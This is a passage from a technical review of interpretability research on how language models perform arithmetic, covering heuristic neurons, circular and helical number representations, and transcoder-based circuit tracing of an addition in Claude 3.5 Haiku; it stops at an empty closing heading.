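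Results for other models and operations were weaker. Steering the ones digit worked in 49.4 per cent of cases in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3 per cent in Llama3-70B. The paper gives both 50 and 640 as the number of neurons used in the larger model. For subtraction in Llama3-8B, the rate was 61.4 per cent with 150 neurons per digit.

A signal that a probe can read may not steer the answer even this often. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a negative result from trying to flip a carry, and so change one digit of the answer, by shifting activations along the direction a probe had found for the carry. The test covered 73 problems and shifted activations at one token in one layer. Du and colleagues may have succeeded because they changed many neurons across 16 layers. If many small contributions support a digit, an edit in one place leaves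 most of them intact.

### The same sum as an equation, a program and a story

All of these experiments used bare equations, so the neurons found might be for reading equations rather than for arithmetic in general. Naganna and colleagues tested this by comparing equations, Python code and word problems in their three Llama models, and concluded that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level".

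Some of the evidence is fairly direct. In each model, the layer at which a probe could first decode the answer was the same for all three formats. For every format and operation, keeping only the neurons that matter in all three formats also preserved more of the model's performance than keeping random neurons.

When measuring the keep-only scores, Naganna and colleagues left all attention heads and all layers before layer 16 intact. Their zero point for faithfulness is a model with every attention head and every MLP neuron ablated. A model that kept no late neurons could therefore still score above zero, so the comparison with random neurons is more informative than the scores themselves.

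The overlap between formats is also smaller than "largely form-invariant" suggests. Naganna and colleagues keep the top 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 over layers 16 to 31, and report 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B. If those 784 come from the top 200 in each layer, they are about a quarter of each format's set, far more than the fewer than one expected by chance. But if only a quarter are common to all three formats, two formats can share at most 62 per cent of their neurons on average. In the original work on heuristic neurons, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division shared about 70 per cent with one another within a single format. On these figures, changing a sum's format changes the set of important neurons at least as much as replacing the plus sign with a minus sign, though the comparison is rough because the two studies ranked neurons differently.

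The highest-ranked neurons overlap most. The overlap, as a share of all neurons in at least one of the three sets, peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the sets grew. Lower-ranked neurons may be specific to one format, or their rankings may be noisier.

### How a story becomes a sum

The operator in "226 − 68 =" is a token that attention can copy, but a word problem may express the operation only through a verb, such as "buys" or "eats". Cheng, Cao and colleagues studied how models handle such problems without written steps (*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, 2025). They generated 3,600 short problems from 1,200 templates and tested instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3 8B.

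Their patching experiments suggest that the model first identifies the operation and only then computes. They copied the vector at the last position from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7, one layer at a time:

- At layers 13 and 14, the probability of 18 rose. The copied vector carried "add" but not yet any numbers, so the model added 11 and 7.
- From layer 15, the probability of 18 fell while that of 8 continued to rise, because the vector now also carried 5 and 3.
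- At layer 18, the probability of 8 levelled off. The copied vector now determined the answer.

Cheng and colleagues also used problems with letters instead of numbers. When they copied the vector from a problem with the answer x − y into one that required 5 + 3, the model's preference shifted from 8 to 2. The same transfer worked between unrelated templates, and for multiplication and division. So the model seems to represent the operation in a form that doesn't depend on the wording, and its later layers can apply it to different operands.

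This supports a shared mechanism in the late layers, but the steps leading to it differ. In bare equations, a head in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, whereas in the word problems the operation reaches that position only at layers 13 and 14.

Mamidanna and colleagues found an even sharper difference. The table shows how many of the full model's correct answers stayed correct in their restricted version of Llama-3-8B, where information about the operands moves between positions only in layers 15 and 16.

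| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of … and … is" | 100% | 100% |
| Question and answer | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add … to …" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model solved more than 99 per cent of the word and code problems. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these formats require additional components to understand language or code.

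The code prompts suggest what those components might do. A program sets `a = 34` and `b = 25`, then prints `a + b`. Early layers may copy the value 34 to the later "a", where the last position can read it. The restricted version would block this copying. Similar copying could happen between the sentences of a word problem.

The near-zero scores could also reflect damage from the method, since the results depended heavily on how the researchers blocked the exchange. Four other ways of blocking it left the model with no correct answers. Two layers of reading are also not enough for every model, even for equations. Pythia-6.9B needed seven and GPT-J eight, and even then the restricted models kept only 44 to 79 per cent of the correct answers.

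### Does a repaired answer show a shared circuit?

Naganna and colleagues found that copying the shared neurons' activations from a format the model solved into an equation it failed usually corrects the answer. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90 per cent of failures. With activations from code, the rate was less stable and fell as more neurons were copied. They conclude that the failures come from the activation states of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

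But copying may just transfer the answer. If a neuron raises the logit of "158" in a word problem, copying its activation into an equation adds the same vector there, which would help the right answer even if the model had worked it out differently in the two formats. Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows that copying can transfer an answer, because by layer 18 the copied vector made the model give the donor problem's answer to a problem with different operands. Most of the layers that Naganna and colleagues patched are at that depth or later.

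A control with mismatched operands would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, activations from a solved word problem about 34 + 52 could be copied into a failed equation for 226 + 68. An answer of 86 would mean the neurons carried a finished answer, while 294 would mean they restored a state that let the model do its own calculation. Naganna and colleagues define such a control in their methods, but their text reports results only for matched operands and random neurons. Without those results, the high recovery rates are weak evidence about where the failures originate. The late neurons may work correctly but receive poor input from earlier layers, where the formats differ most.

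### Do the neurons keep their labels?

If the formats share a mechanism, a neuron should have the same role in each. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons separately for each format and compared the families of heuristics, such as result range or operand pattern. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6 per cent of these neurons had the same set of families in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 per cent for addition and 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations.

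They also report a more lenient measure, the intersection over union of a neuron's families in two formats. A neuron with the families "result pattern" and "result modulo" in equations, and the same two plus "result range" in code, would score 0.67. The average was 0.75. Most neurons seem to keep most of their families but gain or lose one between formats. Because the threshold is fixed, a small change in activations can add or remove a family.

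Shuffling the labels among neurons produced much lower agreement. For addition, for example, only 5 per cent of labels matched exactly. But for multiplication, the similarity was 0.57 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.76 with the real ones. Many multiplication labels are so common that two unrelated neurons often share them.

Some agreement between formats is automatic, because result labels depend partly on a neuron's output vector, which is identical in every format. The shuffling test can't correct for this either. Operand labels, which depend only on activations, differ more between formats. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the number of result-range assignments was 387 for equations and 389 for code, but the number of operand-range assignments fell from 167 to 96. A better test would compare each neuron's raw activations on the same operands in different formats.

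*Arithmetic in the Wild* comes closer to that with tasks that look even less like equations. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 are involved in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire, the company where much of the research took place, summarizes it in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The summary plots individual neurons across the four tasks, and their firing patterns look very similar.

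The researchers also copied part of the last position's vector from questions about months into unrelated additions with different operands. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the sum predicted from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The transfer also worked for many month questions that the model had answered incorrectly. For "twenty months after October", the copied vector could produce 30, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

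This is stronger evidence for shared late computation than a repair with matched operands, because the copied information is a number that doesn't appear in the month question. But it comes from a single layer of one model. In the steering experiments, the researchers had to make the signals ten times as large as normal to change the month by editing the sum directly, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason.

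## Numbers as circles and helices: the case for an algorithm

Du and colleagues found it easiest to change a last digit into one of its neighbours on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The rival account of arithmetic is based on arranging numbers in a circle. It started with small networks trained only on modular addition, which keeps the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as a 12-hour clock does when 8 + 6 gives 2.

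In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Such a network first memorises its training problems and fails on all others. Much later, its accuracy on unseen problems rises suddenly, which is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds, then used this to track its development during training. They found three phases: memorisation, the formation of a general circuit, and a cleanup that removes the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), accuracy jumps during cleanup because until then the memorised answers outweigh a general method the network has already learned. The mechanism can therefore change gradually even when accuracy rises suddenly.

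### The Clock

The general method treats each number as an angle. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and not the angle itself. For a circle of period $T$, let $\omega = 2\pi/T$. The position of the sum then follows from the angle-addition identities:

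$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

Every term multiplies something about $a$ by something about $b$, so a purely linear network couldn't compute them. To score a candidate answer $c$, the network takes the dot product of the sum's position with that of $c$:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c = \cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

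This equals 1 when $c$ is correct. On a large circle it is almost as high for the neighbours of $c$, so the network adds the scores from several circles:

$$S(c) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}.$$

The table shows this calculation for 90 + 68 = 158, using periods that researchers later found in language models and giving each circle equal weight.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
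|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 157 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 156 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 153 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods clearly separate 158 from its neighbours, but only the longest period separates it from 168, and only slightly. None of the four periods separates it from 58, because they all divide 100. The two numbers are equivalent in addition modulo 100, but a model that does ordinary addition has to distinguish them, so it needs some further signal for size.

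### The Pizza, and a vote among cosines

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described networks that average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. The average is

$$\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left[\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right],$$

so its direction is half the angle of the sum. On a clock face, 1 and 5 average towards 3, and their sum is 6. The first factor is a weakness of this method. 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, and the network has to rely on its other circles. The training settings influenced which procedure a network learned, and some networks contained both. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to find one method in much larger models.

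More recent work suggests that the two are versions of the same method. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with a single layer of 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave over the numbers from 0 to 22, with one frequency and a phase $\phi$ that sets where the wave peaks. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the neuron receives the sum of two cosines. The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares this sum:

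$$\left[\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\cos(\omega y+\phi)\right]^2 = 2\cos^2\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\left[1+\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\phi)\right].$$

The square thus contains a cosine of $x+y$, although the neuron received $x$ and $y$ separately. The neuron's output weights follow another cosine wave with phase $2\phi$, so the neuron tends to promote the right answer. It also promotes some wrong answers, which vary with its phase. These errors cancel across many neurons with evenly spread phases, and He and colleagues call the result a majority vote.

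The network was trained with ReLU, but replacing ReLU with the square or the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100 per cent. Replacing it with a purely linear function reduced accuracy to 4.1 per cent, about chance. This supports the account, in which the computation depends only on the part of the function that gives the same output for an input and its negative.

Each neuron's vote is partly wrong, and combining the votes leaves one error. The factor $\cos^2(\omega(x-y)/2)$, the square of the factor that shortens the average in the Pizza, is the same for every phase, so it doesn't cancel, and it creates smaller false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$. For example, 17 + 9 is 3 modulo 23. If all 11 frequencies have equal weight, the formula gives 3 a score of 5.25 on an arbitrary scale. The false peaks, 11 and 18, score 2.375 each, and all other numbers score −0.5. The right answer still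 scores more than twice as high as any other number.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found neurons of this kind in networks with one to four layers, including the architectures behind both the Clock and the Pizza. They compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only such number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks' looser version, each neuron fires for a set of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and the answer is the number that the most sets support.

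They also prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. For random frequencies to give the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90 per cent probability, their formula requires six frequencies at modulus 113 and seven at modulus 1,000. The networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to eight. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, add that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like combinations later. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the input to one neuron matches the theoretical wave almost perfectly across all pairs of operands.

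On an activation plot, many of these neurons would look like heuristics. Each fires for some of the problems and promotes several answers, most of them wrong. Yet the whole network can solve every problem in its domain, including ones it never saw in training. Finding similar neurons in a language model therefore isn't evidence for or against a general method.

### Circles in language models

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) extended the idea to language models. A Fourier transform measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period. The transform of the number tokens' vectors, taken in numerical order, peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic, these periodic components were critical for addition.

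The peaks alone prove very little. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in every language model they examined, in word vectors from before the transformer, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could recover the last digit from its number vectors no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, the average vectors for the ten last digits differed, but individual numbers were scattered so widely around those averages that the groups overlapped.

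Pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters passed the probing test for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. In the 300-million-parameter transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, information about these remainders built up smoothly during training, without the sudden jump seen in networks trained on modular addition.

Learning to add doesn't necessarily produce circles, however. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums. When operands had up to nine digits and took several tokens, the models learned clean remainders in every run. When every operand and sum was a single token, as in most studies of heuristic neurons, the representation depended on the optimiser and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. The circles in Llama 3 may therefore come from ordinary text, and the model could have them without using them to add. Testing whether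 it uses them requires intervening on them.

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with operands from 0 to 99. Given a short instruction before the sum, the models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model represents a number $a$ as

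$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top},$$

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the model's vectors, places these nine values in the residual stream. A line and one circle together form an ordinary helix, like a corkscrew. Here four circles share one line.

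To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first operand, replaced that operand's vector with the fitted vector for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ rose. They compared the helix with the real vector (a full patch) and with three other approximations: PCA, which keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most; the circles without the line; and a polynomial. The table shows the best result over all layers of GPT-J.

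| Task | Full patch | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, without remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

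For addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the real vector's effect and clearly outperformed PCA. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked for the other 20 per cent, while one fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix from the operand's vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat $a$. On division by 5 the helix does no better than the polynomial, so the circles seem to add little there. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that matters for other tasks. They tested subtraction only with 23 as the second operand.

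They also suggest that a model may use circles because small errors matter less on a circle of period 10, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, than on a straight line. A line fits GPT-J's number vectors very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer to fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself solves more than 80 per cent.

### From two helices to one

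Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for $a + b$, with some help from attention.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits.

At the last position, a nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ sometimes reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 PCA directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J could still solve 80 per cent of the problems when they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. They then modelled each neuron's preactivation, its value before the nonlinearity, as a sum of linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Each neuron's formula has 27 constants, far fewer than the 10,000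 problems. The model kept about 75 per cent of its performance when these formulas replaced the real preactivations.

The formulas for neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend mostly on $a$ and $b$ separately, while those for neurons in later layers depend mostly on $a + b$. This resembles the order of indirect and direct heuristics in Llama3-8B. A neuron whose input has a certain period also tends to promote tokens at that period.

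Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the third step is the weak point. They don't know how the MLP layers create the helix for $a + b$. They suspect that the layers use the angle-addition identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation. Without the third step, there is no evidence that the model adds angles. If GPT-J represents all numbers as helices, the answer might be a helix however the model found it, even if it used a bag of heuristics.

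The case is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for $a + b$ had less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method, perhaps because of its gated MLP layers. They point out that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B unlike any they saw in GPT-J. The evidence for the helix method is thus strongest in GPT-J, and the evidence for heuristic neurons is strongest in Llama3-8B.

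GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Similarly, in the table for 90 + 68, the closest rival to the correct answer, 158, is 58, followed by 148 and 168 with equal scores. Forgotten carries do not seem to explain the low answers, because the last digits were no more likely to require a carry when the answer was 10 too low than when the model made other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead trace the errors to the conversion into logits. But a bag of heuristics could make the same mistakes if its last-digit neurons were reliable and its ranges too wide.

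### How circles can produce heuristic neurons

A single neuron that reads from a circle can look like a range, remainder or digit detector. The following is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose a neuron receives a cosine of the result $s$ and fires only above some threshold. The wave

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10}$$

is 1 for results ending in 8 and 0.809 for those ending in 7 or 9. With a threshold of 0.81, the neuron fires only for a final 8. A slower wave with a lower threshold gives a range instead. A cosine of period 100 that peaks at 165 is 0.588 at 150 and at 180, so a threshold just below that, at 0.587, lets through the 31 numbers from 150 to 180.

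| Period | Peak | Threshold | Numbers that pass | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | even numbers | modulo |
| 5 | 3 | 0.31 | remainder 3 on division by 5 | modulo |
| 10 | 8 | 0.81 | numbers ending in 8 | pattern "..8" |
| 100 | 54.5 | 0.95 | 50–59, 150–159 and so on | pattern ".5." |
| 100 | 165 | 0.587 | 50–80, 150–180, 250–280 and so on | range, if it doesn't repeat |
| 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 5–25, 55–75 and so on | no template |

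The last row reproduces the pattern of the neuron from Nikankin and colleagues that repeats every 50 numbers and fits none of their types.

To fire for only one range, the neuron needs something to stop the wave from making it fire again every 100 numbers. The linear part of the helix can do this for two-digit operands, whose sums go no higher than 198. An upward slope can keep the neuron from firing for 50 to 80 while still letting it fire for 150 to 180, if the neuron's peak and threshold are slightly different. With larger numbers, the same slope would make the neuron fire even more for 250 to 280. It would need another signal, such as a wave of period 200 that peaks at 165 and is lowest at 65 and 265. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's neurons often promote tokens with a period of 200.

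A neuron can also get a heuristic label without having a sharp threshold, because the matching procedure only ranks problems. A neuron whose activation is a smooth wave of period 10 in the first operand, peaking at 8, would get a perfect score for "first operand ends in 8", so we can't tell from the label whether a neuron follows a rule about digits or a wave.

Some heuristics don't fit this geometry. Llama3-8B has a neuron that responds to multiples of 13 in multiplication and promotes them, though no combination of these circles singles them out. Fu and colleagues had little success reading remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 from the number vectors of their own transformer. If such neurons are labelled correctly, later layers must compute or look up properties that circles based on the decimal system don't provide.

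### Twenty-eight neurons on six circles

Nikankin and colleagues discussed circular features in 2024, before the helix paper appeared. They called the Fourier findings significant but "only a part of a more complex mechanism", which also includes other features and heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. Heuristic neurons built on circles would fit that description. Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from circles for the operands to a circle for the answer.

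The best evidence on this step comes from Goodfire's study of Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The researchers trained linear probes that could read the sine and cosine of a sum from the last position for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They identified the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors point mostly into the part of the residual stream that carries the answer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent.

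The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. A neuron that fires periodically as the sum increases also writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the output vectors in each group, scaled by the neurons' activations, add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that group's circle, so no single neuron has to point to 22. Goodfire describes the layer as solving several small modular additions in parallel.

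The timing of the computation also fits this account. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, the researchers could replace either input just before the MLP layer and get the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. After the layer, replacing an input no longer worked well, but they could replace the answer itself. In ordinary sums, replacing an input before the layer worked only about 60 per cent of the time, possibly because the model had already begun to combine the operands in earlier layers.

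Some of the neurons seem to perform the kind of multiplication that the angle-addition identities require. A gated neuron multiplies two terms. In neuron 8887, one term responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. The product is large for "six hours after 15:00". About 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the two terms in this way for months, weekdays and hours. None of them do so in ordinary addition, where both terms depend on both operands.

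These neurons also look a lot like heuristics. Neuron 8887 responds to a condition on both operands, as do some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled. One of the two period-2 neurons fires for an even number plus an odd one, and the other fires only for two even numbers, so neither computes parity in general. When the researchers set just these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity, as expected if the period-2 circle sharpens the answer.

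The study also suggests that a model may not use a circle for addition just because it has one. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months on a circle of their own, with a period of 12. When the model works out what comes six months after August, this kind of circle appears reliably at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has added 6 and 8. The researchers did not study how the model then gets from the sum to the month.

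The decimal circles alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114, which have the same position on every circle because all six periods divide 100. This may be why transferring a sum from a month question into an addition problem sometimes produced the sum plus 100. Steering also required amplifying the signals, which suggests that later layers use information from elsewhere.

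## Neurons or learned features as the unit of explanation

In Goodfire's study, the sum of 28 neurons' outputs points to the right place on each circle, although no single neuron has to point there. If the answer exists only in that sum, explaining each neuron separately may miss it. Many researchers therefore train a second network to split a model's activations into learned features. Each feature is a direction that ideally stands for one property of the input.

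Neurons have the advantage of being parts of the model. A researcher can read a neuron's activation exactly, set it to another value and see what changes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that learned features are entries in a dictionary that researchers fitted to the model afterwards. Another dictionary could contain different features.

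### More properties than neurons

An MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where no nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate separately.

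The main argument against neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several of them. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to store three properties. It could give each property its own pattern of activations:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

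A later layer can check for a property by taking the dot product of the activations with that property's pattern. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network can distinguish the three properties. But neuron 1 is part of all three patterns, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find no single meaning. The method works badly when properties occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the result is 0.5 for each property instead of 1.

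In arithmetic, superposition would mean that the model can use a property such as "the result ends in 8" without any single neuron representing it. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a classifier could decode every digit of the result from 320 neurons, although only a fifth of them individually matched a digit.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

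$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training rewards an accurate $\hat{x}$ and penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. In the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would have three features, one each for A, B and C.

A transcoder reads the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

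$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

One can then trace which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt, and draw the result as a graph. The graph takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. An "error node" supplies any part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder misses.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

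*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". The transcoder had 30 million features.

To see what a feature does, the researchers made operand plots, which show its activity at the "=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had plotted neurons the same way. An operand plot fully describes a feature's behaviour on these sums, but not on other text.

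The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

- On the path for rough size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. That feature feeds another for sums near 92.
- On the path for the last digit, features for operands ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for the combination of the two. The lookup feature then feeds one for sums ending in 5.

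Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough estimate only has to be accurate to within about five, as with the ranges and last digits that determined 226 − 68. The model needs no separate carry, because an estimate based on the whole operands already includes the ten that column addition would carry. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path of intermediate precision.

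The lookup feature is active for two of the 100 pairs of last digits, 6 and 9 in either order. Five such features would cover every sum ending in 5 (0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8), and 55 would cover the table of one-digit sums. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised this table, as many people have.

### Why there is a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't go straight from operands to sums. A feature's activation depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. If the operands contribute separately, as $p(a)$ and $q(b)$, then

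$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect only sums of 5. To detect only those sums, it would need input from features that have already combined the operands.

A simple neuron faces the same limit with ranges. If it fires for 100 + 60 and 60 + 100, it must also fire for 100 + 100 or 60 + 60, so it can't respond only to sums from 150 to 180 unless earlier layers have combined the operands. This helps explain why neurons for results mostly appear in later layers than neurons for operands.

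But the argument doesn't fully apply to gated neurons like those in Llama 3, which multiply two terms. The product of $a+b-149$ and $181-a-b$ is positive only for sums from 150 to 180, so a gated neuron could pick out this range in one step, though it would subtract its output vector for larger sums. The separate lookup step that a transcoder requires may therefore be less necessary in some of the models that transcoders imitate.

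### Changing the features

A graph of the transcoder is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it in Claude 3.5 Haiku by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features. Reversing the features for an operand ending in 6 suppressed the lookup feature and the feature for sums ending in 5, but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted that path but did not affect the last digit.

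The answer 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself in the last place and keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers. The tests clearly show that the two paths are largely separate, but they don't show that the model replaces a suppressed digit with a copy of the other one.

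Reversing the lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. This is good evidence that the rough path alone can produce a nearly correct answer. However, the evidence comes from a single sum, and reversing a feature is a stronger change than removing it.

### From sums to journal citations

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at ordinary documents in which the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. In a business plan, it was active where monthly costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820.

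The lookup feature was also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The feature therefore affects the answer even where the text contains no plus sign and only one of the two operands. They leave open how the model identifies this as a case for addition.

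The result of a lookup can also serve as an intermediate step. In the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Because the context calls for multiplication, these features also feed into others that lead to the correct answer, 27.

### "Carried the 1"

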